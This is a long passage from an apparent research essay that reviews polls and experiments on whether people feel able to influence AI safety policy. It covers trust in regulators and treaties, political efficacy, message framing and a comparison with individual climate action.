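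People with little confidence in government regulation of AI may still want it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22. Some may expect a regulator to do a poor job but think companies would do worse at checking themselves.

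These surveys can't separate doubt about the government's ability to regulate AI from a general distrust of government that has nothing to do with party. A pollster could separate them by asking the same people how well the government regulates medicines or aircraft. If they were equally doubtful about those, their low confidence about AI would have little to do with AI itself. If they trusted the government with aircraft but not with AI, the doubt would be more specific, and a campaign might need to explain what inspectors could check.

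Answers from other countries suggest that people trust some governments more than others to regulate AI, rather than dismissing regulation as hopeless. Combs's *AI anxiety* describes a Pew survey of 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and trusted the European Union more than the United States or China. A median of 27 percent trusted China and 60 percent did not, although people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States. Someone who thought nobody could regulate AI would have little reason to rank governments. But the survey was about regulation in general, and people could trust the EU with privacy rules while doubting that it could stop a catastrophe.

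### Whether a treaty would hold

Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public whether an AI treaty between the United States and China would hold. The nearest evidence concerns how Americans see China, and most of it is discouraging. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 Pew survey of 3,507 adults, in which 17 percent had confidence in Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs, double the share in 2023. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports a November poll in which 28 percent called China an enemy and another 32 percent called it unfriendly.

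Yet people can distrust China and still want to deal with it. More than half of Americans support a policy of cooperation and engagement with China, according to *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026), a study for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Fiske's review likewise found that most people supported a mutual nuclear freeze during the Cold War.

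Asking people whether they trust Xi is a poor substitute for asking whether they think the treaty would work. Negotiators include inspections in treaties because governments don't trust each other. One respondent may think that Xi would cheat if he could, but that inspectors in large data centres would catch him. Another may think that data centres are easy to hide, and so expect even a well-meant treaty to fail. Both would say they lack confidence in Xi, but only the second doubts that the treaty would work (low response efficacy).

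Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority supported slowing China's AI development, but voters were mixed on whether current policies were achieving that. These questions were about holding a rival back rather than making an agreement with it. Pollsters could also ask separately whether people support a treaty or a pause and whether they think it would work, which would show how much of the support comes from people who expect success.

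### How often people call action futile

Multiple-choice questions only measure the doubts that a pollster thinks to include. If many people believed that nothing could be done, some should say so when asked to explain their views. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people to do this in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on AI risk. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans had agreed with it and 26 percent had disagreed.

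Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new US respondents online for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. One comment could count under several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
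| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The list does not include the belief that nothing would work. In the closest comment that Rethink Priorities quotes, someone who wanted more attention paid to AI's advantages said that whatever it becomes is "inevitable". Most people in the control group thought that AI would do what its programmers told it to, and a few thought that regulation would take care of the problem. They rejected the statement because they thought the danger was easy to manage. Similarly, Frantz and colleagues suspected that some climate change deniers would rate their own efficacy highly.

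This is weaker evidence against fatalism than it looks. The statement was about what the world's priorities should be, and someone who thought extinction was unstoppable could still agree that preventing it should be one of them. Any such fatalists would be among the people who agreed, and the researchers did not formally sort those people's comments. The sample was also young, with a mean age of about 34, and the researchers did not weight it to match the US population. The comments are from 2023, when one person dismissed the danger because Siri still couldn't take dictation reliably.

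A more recent study, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), did find some resignation about job losses. In spring 2026, 1,087 US adults answered open-ended questions aloud. Fear was the most common reaction to job losses, and some people called for regulation, while a smaller share said the process was already too far along to stop. Losing a job to AI is a more familiar prospect than extinction, so people may find it easier to imagine when it would be too late to prevent job losses. Asking open-ended questions aloud about AI catastrophe would show whether people are as resigned about that.

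## Whether people feel competent to take part

A person who expects AI safety laws to work may still feel unqualified to ask for them. The retired nurse who gave up on her email lacked internal political efficacy, meaning confidence in her own understanding of the issue.

### From "I don't understand it" to "I have no say"

The nurse might not write to her representative because she can't explain how an AI system works. She might assume that decisions about AI are technical and belong to people who can, so she has nothing useful to say. That assumption is doubtful, because although how to test an AI system is a technical matter, how much danger a company may impose on everyone else is not, and she may have firm views about that.

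People have less everyday experience to draw on when thinking about AI catastrophe than when thinking about taxes or schools, which are also complicated. A shop worker can see how much tax came out of last month's pay without reading a government budget, and nearly every parent once sat in a classroom. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and using a chatbot at work gives little idea of what might go wrong inside a company's laboratory. Experts also disagree in public about how serious the danger is, which leaves outsiders unsure whom to believe. The systems change so quickly that what someone learned last year may be out of date.

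In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 US adults whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Five percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say. Although the question was about interests rather than engineering, 69 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI gave that last answer, compared with 27 percent of those who said they knew a great deal. Some of those who knew hardly anything may simply not have known who runs the companies, but the pattern is what one would expect if people who feel ignorant about the technology also hold back from judging whom it serves.

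People can conclude that they have no say because they doubt their own ability or because they think officials won't listen, and survey questions don't always separate the two reasons. *Internal, External, and Government Political Efficacy*, a study using American survey data, notes that measures of external efficacy often mix a person's own ability with the government's responsiveness. Someone who agrees that "people like me don't have any say" may mean that they wouldn't know what to ask for, or that nobody would act on their request.

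### Control over AI in one's own life

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. Fifty-seven percent felt they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives, 30 percent some, and 13 percent a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent in 2024, while 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had and 21 percent weren't sure.

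If lack of knowledge were the main reason people feel powerless over AI, those who understand it well should rarely feel that way. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, described in the center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, asked the public and AI experts the same questions.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control over AI in their lives | 59% | 46% |
| Have a great deal or quite a bit of control | 14% | 23% |
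| Want more control | 55% | 57% |
| Are comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Are unsure how much control they want | 26% | 4% |

Even if knowledge explains the whole 13-point gap in the first row, nearly half of the experts still felt that they lacked control. An engineer who knows exactly how a hiring algorithm works can't stop an employer from using it. Knowledge could still affect people's sense of control in two ways that partly cancel out, by making them better at avoiding AI and more aware of how much of it they can't avoid. Experts may notice AI in more places, since 79 percent of them thought Americans interact with it at least several times a day, while 27 percent of the public thought they did so themselves. The experts differed most from the public in knowing how much control they wanted.

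Differences between groups also make lack of knowledge a poor explanation. In the June 2025 survey, 62 percent of people with postgraduate degrees felt they had little or no control, compared with 54 percent of those with a high school education or less, even though the postgraduates were much more likely to have heard a lot about AI (60 percent against 38). In contrast, adults under 30 had heard more about AI than those aged 65 and over and were much less likely to feel they lacked control (42 percent against 74).

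The answers also don't seem to measure political influence. White adults were more likely than Black adults to say they had little or no control (63 percent versus 45 percent), which would be surprising if people had been thinking about their power over government.

Highly skilled people and people in authority want more control over AI too. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes Formula 1 drivers complaining about AI's role in deciding how their engines deploy power at critical moments. It also cites research in which 86 percent of business owners and senior executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was moving power from workers to employers.

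These people want control over different things, and few of them have catastrophe in mind. An executive who wants to keep company data away from competitors may have no interest in a treaty. The same article reports that voters, when made to choose, leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control. So the 61 percent who want more control over AI in their own lives would not necessarily campaign for limits on superintelligence if they felt more competent.

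### Confidence, knowledge and support for policy

In *When citizens support AI policies*, University of Florida researchers Liu, Makady and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,252 responses to a national online survey to look for a link between confidence with AI and political views about it. They measured what they called AI efficacy, which *Empowering Citizens in the Age of AI*, from the university's College of Journalism and Communications, defines as a person's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI effectively.

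In Liu and colleagues' model, people who follow more news about AI discuss it more, people who discuss it more have higher AI literacy, and people with higher literacy are more supportive of AI policies and regulation. They found this indirect link only among people with high AI efficacy. People with little confidence might therefore follow AI news closely without being any more supportive of regulation than people who ignore it.

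The college announced the study under the title *Frequent Consumption of AI-Related News Can Lead to Increased AI Literacy*, but a single survey can't show that reading the news causes the increase. The researchers chose the order of the steps, and the reverse order is plausible. Someone who already wants regulation may look for news about it, and a general interest in technology could raise news reading, discussion, literacy and confidence together. A stronger test would be to give a randomly chosen group training that makes them more confident with AI, then compare their conversations and policy views with those of people who had no training.

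Even a successful experiment of this kind would not show whether feeling able to influence AI policy leads people to act, because the study defines AI efficacy as confidence in using the technology and measures support for policy rather than political action. A designer who makes images with AI every day may have no idea how to argue for a safety law.

Hal Xu's study comes closer to internal political efficacy because it covers people's willingness to take part in governing AI. *Drivers of Citizens' Willingness to Engage in AI Governance* (Bruns, 2026) summarises Xu's conference talk about it. Xu studied about 500 people in each of the United States, Spain and Australia, and separated what they knew about AI from what they thought they knew. People who knew more tended to be less willing to take part, while those who were confident in their knowledge or had more experience using AI tended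 to be more willing.

This resembles the split in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where high scorers were less hopeful about prevention and self-described experts were more hopeful. Perhaps people who learn about AI realize how much they don't know, or how few ways the public has to influence it. Distrust may also matter. In Xu's study, people with populist attitudes, which set ordinary citizens against elites, were generally more willing to take part, but well-informed populists in the United States were more likely to withdraw. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching someone about AI would make them less willing to take part.

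People can become more confident that they understand AI without knowing much about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. The researchers also asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 percent. If the only choices were accurate and inaccurate, guessing would have produced about the same score. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent.

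If Xu's pattern holds more widely, more people may feel ready to take part in decisions about AI as more of them use it, whether or not they are better informed. A campaign that only needs signatures might welcome this, but one preparing people to speak at a public hearing would have more reason to worry.

### Who feels least informed

The table shows the share of each group of Americans in the March Quinnipiac University Poll who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and the share who said they didn't know enough to judge whether AI's leaders represented their interests.

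| Group | Know a great deal or a good amount | Don't know enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 43% |
| Women | 41% | 49% |
| Four-year college degree | 55% | 40% |
| No four-year degree | 39% | 49% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 64% | 39% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 29% | 51% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 11% | 76% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 42% | 48% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 61% | 42% |

Age makes the largest difference. Income matters less than it appears to in the table, because only the richest households differ much from the rest. Among people earning between $100,000 and $200,000, 46 percent said they knew a great deal or a good amount, which is not much higher than the share among people earning less than $50,000.

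People who feel less informed about AI may actually know less, or they may just be more modest. The gaps by education and income seem to be at least partly real. The Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, on a survey from late 2024, found that people with more education or higher incomes also knew more about AI. The Quinnipiac figures don't show whether men know more than women, because they only measure how people rate themselves. Women feel less informed than men, but they don't seem to feel less in control. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57 percent of both men and women felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives.

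Women and people on low incomes may also be more reluctant to say who should be in charge of AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The options included the US government, private firms and several kinds of partnership, but the most common answer was "none of the above". In an analysis that accounted for sex, age, income and views on AI together, men's odds of choosing a partnership between government and business over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times women's. The odds for people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were about 2.9 times those for people in the lowest income band.

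Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. On that reading, women and poorer people lacked one more often. But the question was about trust, so some of them may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

### Whether lay people need technical knowledge

Writing to a legislator about AI may not require the skills that technical jobs in AI safety do. People who live near a proposed nuclear power station can decide whether cheaper electricity is worth a small chance of a serious accident, even if they couldn't design a reactor. Patients can insist that companies test medicines before selling them without knowing how to run a trial. On this view, experts should estimate how likely various outcomes are, and the public should say how much risk is acceptable, in return for what, and who should decide. A nurse could write that companies must prove a system is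 safe before they release it, and leave the tests to engineers.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute in which almost three in four Americans supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. Most people also have a view about the pace of AI development. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that only 16 percent were unsure whether it was too fast, too slow or about right.

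People can answer questions about AI oversight consistently without knowing how inspectors would examine a data centre. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10. The higher people rated it, the less likely they were to say that no oversight was necessary or to trust private firms, and the more likely they were to choose a partnership between countries. This consistency is some evidence that their opinions are substantial enough to be useful to a legislator.

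Evidence also suggests that people apply their values when they judge AI. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in Britain about eight uses of AI. Sixty-three percent of people with left-wing views worried that facial recognition in policing could lead to false accusations, compared with 45 percent of those with right-wing views. After the researchers accounted for education, digital skills and other characteristics, political views still predicted, for most of the uses, whether people thought the benefits outweighed their concerns, but the relationships were fairly weak. Earlier work cited in the paper found that political beliefs also affect how people judge the risks of nuclear power.

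People can't settle every policy question by their values alone, though. Two people may both put avoiding human extinction above almost everything else and still disagree about a national pause, because one expects it to give safety researchers more time and the other expects it to let less careful developers abroad get ahead. Each has to learn more or decide which experts to trust. Sippy and colleagues found that in Britain, digital skills and income were more strongly related than politics to whether people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Opinions about regulation therefore seem to reflect people's circumstances and experience of technology as well as their values.

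A more practical objection is that legislators and opponents discount what lay people say about technical matters. Suppose the nurse tells a committee that she supports a safety bill, and a company's lobbyist replies that the bill's definition of "advanced AI" would cover harmless software. If she can't answer, she may seem not to understand the bill, and even a legislator who shares her values may give the lobbyist's view more weight.

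This is plausible, but public opinion polls can't test it because it concerns how officials react. The Rutgers quiz gives officials some reason to be careful about factual claims from the public, including confident people who use AI every day, but no reason to dismiss people's preferences about risk. Someone can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still have a clear view on whether a company should be allowed to put their life at risk.

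Surveys of officials would be more useful. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 about the effects of AI and how to regulate it. Researchers could add an experiment to a survey like this. Some officials would read a letter in which a constituent says only what risks she would accept, and others would read the same letter with a technical argument added. If both groups gave the letter equal weight, the objection would be much weaker, at least for letters.

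How much the objection matters also depends on what people ask for. A demand to test AI systems before release is hard to discredit on technical grounds, while a demand for a particular limit on computing power raises questions that most supporters couldn't answer. A campaign could have its own experts answer those questions and ask other supporters to speak about the risks they are willing to accept.

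Campaigners might also want to be careful about telling people to educate themselves first. Pew's June 2025 survey found that 73 percent of Americans already thought it extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is. Someone like the nurse could easily take more such advice as confirmation that she should leave the subject to others.

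## Whether efficacy beliefs lead to action

A campaign might convince a retired nurse that she understands AI safety rules well enough to write a letter about them, yet she might never write it. Few researchers measure what people do after their efficacy beliefs rise. Many survey people once and find that those with stronger efficacy beliefs are also more active, but this could be because taking part makes people confident. Others use messages to raise people's efficacy beliefs, then ask only what they intend to do.

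### Efficacy and protest

Much of the evidence comes from research on protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 53 samples from this research, with 12,758 people in total. The efficacy questions asked, for example, whether a group could solve its problem by acting together, or whether a protest would make the government more likely to change its plans. The pooled result therefore combines collective efficacy with external political efficacy, the second link in the chain.

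The average correlation between efficacy and collective action was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It depended heavily on what researchers counted as action. The last column shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in action that efficacy accounts for.

| What the studies measured | Samples | Correlation with efficacy | Share of variation |
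|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to protest | 2 | 0.70 | 49% |
| Intentions to protest | 37 | 0.36 | 13% |
| Behaviour | 14 | 0.25 | 6% |

Even the behaviour figure may be too high, because it includes people's reports of their own past actions. Someone who joined a successful march last year may believe marches work because of it. Van Zomeren and colleagues checked for this by separating out the studies that allowed causal conclusions, because researchers had either manipulated efficacy or measured it before the action. The average correlation was 0.36 both in these studies and in the rest. This is good evidence that efficacy affects something, but the comparison combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it doesn't show that raising efficacy gets more people to take part.

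Efficacy also mattered more in disputes over a particular event, such as a rise in tuition fees (0.39), than in protests against lasting disadvantages, such as those faced by an ethnic minority (0.25). AI catastrophe fits neither category well. Residents fighting a data centre resemble students fighting higher fees, but people who fear human extinction aren't complaining that their group is worse off than another.

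People also protest for reasons other than efficacy. A sense of injustice and identification with a group correlated with action about as strongly as efficacy did (0.35 and 0.38), and in the 27 samples that measured all three, each predicted action independently of the other two. Some people who doubt that a protest against an AI company will work may go anyway because they are angry or because their friends in the movement are going.

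### Messages that try to raise efficacy

If efficacy beliefs make people act, a message that strengthens them should make people more willing to act. Hart and Feldman tested this on 1,426 US adults. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of six invented news stories about climate change. Each story was optimistic or pessimistic about one of three things: whether ordinary people can take political action, whether the US government responds to them, and whether its policies would limit the damage. Participants then rated their own efficacy and said how likely they were, over the next year, to contact officials, join a rally, sign a petition, volunteer or donate.

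All three beliefs predicted these intentions. On the seven-point scales used for both, people who scored one point higher on internal or external efficacy scored about 0.3 points higher on intended action, with the other two beliefs held constant. For response efficacy, the difference was nearly 0.4 points.

The stories themselves did much less, and only two of the six clearly changed the belief they were written to change. The optimistic story about ordinary people raised internal efficacy to 4.87, compared with 4.51 in the control group. The pessimistic story about government lowered external efficacy from 3.35 to 3.02, while the optimistic one left it at 3.36, even though external efficacy started lowest and so had the most room to rise. If the same is true of AI, it will be hard for an article to reassure people like the software engineer, who assumes that ministers listen only to companies.

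Even the successful story had little effect on intentions through internal efficacy. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Hart and Feldman estimated that the story raised internal efficacy by 0.31 points. Each point of internal efficacy was associated with 0.28 points more intended action, so the gain in intention was about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (0.31 × 0.28). This calculation assumes that internal efficacy causes intention. The experiment didn't establish that, because more confident people may differ in other ways.

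Frantz and colleagues also found strong correlations but weak effects from messages. In their seven climate experiments, politics, gender, ethnicity and belief in climate change together explained about 25 percent of the variation in people's intentions, and adding beliefs about threat and efficacy raised this to 46 percent. The messages ranged from an article about how quickly the air cleared over two Indian cities during the COVID-19 lockdown to an exercise in which people imagined that the world had solved its environmental problems and described their neighbourhood in thirty years.

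Messages designed to raise efficacy beliefs did so by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A typical person who saw one had stronger efficacy beliefs than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. When the researchers pooled all seven experiments, they found no reliable effect on intentions. Intentions rose in two individual experiments, including one in which people read about scientists whose predictions had come true, but that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger sample.

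The seven experiments are only weak evidence that efficacy beliefs don't affect intentions to act. In the pooled data, people who were one standard deviation higher in efficacy were about 0.33 standard deviations higher in intentions. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, raising efficacy by 0.21 standard deviations would raise intentions by only about 0.07. A simple experiment would need roughly 3,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and the seven experiments had 3,761 people in total. Efficacy may well matter, but reading one article or doing one writing exercise seems to be a poor way to increase it.

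Frantz and colleagues expected collective efficacy to be especially important, since nobody can stop climate change alone. Yet adding collective threat and collective efficacy to the personal measures raised the variation explained only from 46.2 to 46.8 percent. They suggest that Americans may be too individualistic to think in terms of "we". The small increase may also be due to their questions, which were about "people in general". Someone can have little faith in people in general but still believe in an organised campaign, which is closer to what van Zomeren and colleagues studied.

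### An experiment with articles about AI

Most tests of messages about AI risk measure whether people become more worried. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI harms, and stories with an identifiable victim raised concern more than statistical ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event where a talk and discussion raised the audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause an existential catastrophe from 50 to 70 percent. Neither result shows whether anyone became more likely to act.

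For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported their emotions and their views on the risk, regulation and a pause.

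The fear article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high), readers of the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to answer 1, and the share answering 7 rose from 2 percent to 9 percent. The article would probably have raised perceived risk more if readers had found it as credible as the other articles.

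Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. She attributed the hope article's result partly to its credibility and partly to response efficacy, the belief that regulation would be effective. Feeling hopeful did not seem to explain it, and people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation.

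The fear article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause on some AI development, while the hope article reduced support. Perhaps people who read about promising safety work saw less need to stop. If so, a campaign that persuades people that researchers are learning to control AI could increase support for a regulator but weaken support for a pause.

In the same experiment, readers of the fear and hope articles reported stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information and to start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The effects were small, and both fearful and hopeful feelings contributed to them. Witte's theory predicts that frightened people with low efficacy will avoid the subject, but an article containing only dangers made people more willing to read and talk about it. Perhaps nearly everyone feels capable of doing these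 things, and the result might have been different for a harder action such as writing to a legislator.

These findings need some caution, as Roniger advised. She said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. When a researcher makes many comparisons, a few will usually look significant by chance. She also wrote only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in ways other than their emotional tone. She assigned the articles at random but couldn't do the same with the belief that regulation works, so some readers may have favoured regulation for another reason and then rated it as effective because they favoured it.

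### Experiments that counted actions

Support and intentions can be poor guides to what people do. Frantz and colleagues cite research in which intentions explained only 27 percent of the variation in environmental behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by counting signatures on real petitions.

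Two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults in total, tested whether an AI model could persuade people to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Some people talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign, while the control group talked to a model about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

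The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people. The "impact efficacy" approach told people about the difference their action could make. Others appealed to people's emotions, helped them plan exactly how they would act, or asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. All eight increased signing. A combination of every approach increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2, while information about the issue increased it least, by 16.2. The efficacy approach fell somewhere in the middle, raising it by no more than 20.6 points.

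Telling people that their action matters can increase real action, but appeals to other motives work about as well. This may be because signing takes so little effort that people can do it even if they think one signature makes almost no difference. Efficacy beliefs could matter more for spending an evening on a letter or changing careers, where people who expect to fail have more to lose by trying.

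Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a conversation changed people's opinions and how much it made them sign, across the 15 versions tested in the first experiment. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get signatures. A campaign therefore can't use Roniger's results for regulation and a pause to work out which article would produce more letters.

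The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, since most Americans already tell pollsters they want safety standards. But the participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to spend seven minutes on the subject.

A longer programme may achieve more than a single message. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, gave 31 university students in the Netherlands a six-week course on climate action. The students recorded their behaviour for two weeks before the course, two weeks after it and another two weeks three months later. Climate advocacy, activism and civic participation increased. The control group had only 27 people. The course also targeted 12 psychological factors at once, so it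 is unclear how much of the increase came from efficacy.

### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners also disagree about which danger to mention first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against leading with extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI risk. In October 2025, the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 US adults to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (roughly, a threat to humanity's survival).

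They used best-worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. If the four messages were about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, someone who picked jobs as most compelling and extinction as least compelling also showed that they would rank children and weapons between the two.

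Suppose 100 people see the same four messages, and each picks the best and the worst. A simple score for a message is the number of people who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst. The figures below are invented.

| Theme | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

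In the actual test, jobs scored highest on average, and children also scored well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* similarly reports that most people worry more about immediate problems with AI than about a future in which it threatens humanity.

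However, the scores only compare the messages with each other. In the invented example, they would add up to zero whatever the four messages were, because everyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one. The scores would be the same whether all 100 people were ready to sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them were. A low score for extinction therefore means that people found other messages more compelling, but it can't show that warnings of extinction fail to move anyone.

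An average can also obscure the people a campaign most needs. In the example, the ten people who chose extinction as the best message might include the only two who would give up their weekends to volunteer. A mass petition needs broad appeal, but a small organisation could do well with a message that most people dislike.

With only three messages per theme, the wording of each could matter too. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero.

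The test by Trippenbach and colleagues didn't vary efficacy either. It compared messages about different dangers, but didn't compare messages with and without a reason to think action would work. This may matter because people in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may thus leave people thinking about retraining when the campaign wants them to write to a legislator. Nobody in the test had a chance to sign or send anything, so the results are people's judgments of what would move them.

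Trippenbach and colleagues used a separate survey from June 2025 to decide whom to approach. It covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world, and recommended approaching two of the groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, protest more often than average and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are slightly older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves.

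Both groups are sensible places to look for activists, but largely because the researchers picked them partly for their willingness to take civic action. The survey doesn't show that a message about jobs would make them do more. Jobs could be the wrong topic to start with for World Guardians, who felt their own jobs were fairly safe and were concerned about existential risks from AI and its use in war.

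Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should begin with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win measures such as safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They argue that warnings about extinction have weak appeal because people are reluctant to think about death, understand exponential growth poorly and have never experienced anything comparable. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI, and that a campaign about everyday harms could stall at measures like parental controls for chatbots.

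That last possibility is a serious problem for anyone who wants a treaty or a ban on superintelligence. People angry about job losses might be satisfied with unemployment pay, and people worried about children might be satisfied with age limits. Neither measure would stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. Campaigners who lead with extinction can at least be sure their supporters know what the campaign is trying to prevent. Some of them have also taken the warning directly to legislators, whom the Seismic test did not cover.

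But their own evidence about the public is no stronger. Wilson, who wants a mass movement built around catastrophic risk, ran a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about it. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent more supportive of federal regulation. People may be bad at judging how much their own views have changed, and the participants could probably guess what answer the material was meant to produce.

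A fairer comparison would randomly give people a message about jobs or one about extinction, invite both groups in the same way to write to a legislator, and record how many letters they write and what they ask for. The jobs message might produce twice as many letters, but if most of the writers asked for retraining schemes, a campaign for a treaty would have gained very little.

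## Why individuals have fewer things to do about AI than about climate change

Many of the things people can do about climate change are private choices, such as selling their car or giving up meat, that don't need a politician's agreement. People can also vote, protest and write letters. Those political actions are most of what an AI campaigner can suggest, because few private choices would help with AI.

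### What a household can do about climate change

Wynes and Nicholas (2017), in *The climate mitigation gap*, used 39 earlier sources to estimate how much various choices reduce a person's greenhouse gas emissions in developed countries. They measured emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

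| Action | Tonnes saved per year |
|---|---|
| Have one fewer child | 58.6 |
| Live without a car | 2.4 |
| Take one fewer transatlantic round trip | 1.6 |
| Eat a plant-based diet | 0.8 |
| Wash clothes in cold water | 0.25 |
| Recycle everything possible | about 0.2 |
| Change the light bulbs | about 0.1 |

The figure for children is the least certain. It includes half of a child's future emissions for each parent, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on, so it depends on how people who aren't born yet will live. The other figures are approximate too. Someone who gives up a car may take the bus, which also produces emissions, or spend the money they save on a flight.

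*Quantifying the potential for climate change mitigation of consumption options* (Ivanova, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) found similar results across 53 studies. The median saving was 0.8 tonnes from a vegan diet and more than 1.7 from living without a car. The ten best options together would save an average of 9.2 tonnes per person, which would leave the average North American, who starts at 13.4 tonnes, with about 4. The world average has to fall to about 2.8 by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Even a very conscientious household therefore needs governments and companies to change as well, though it can do a lot before they do.

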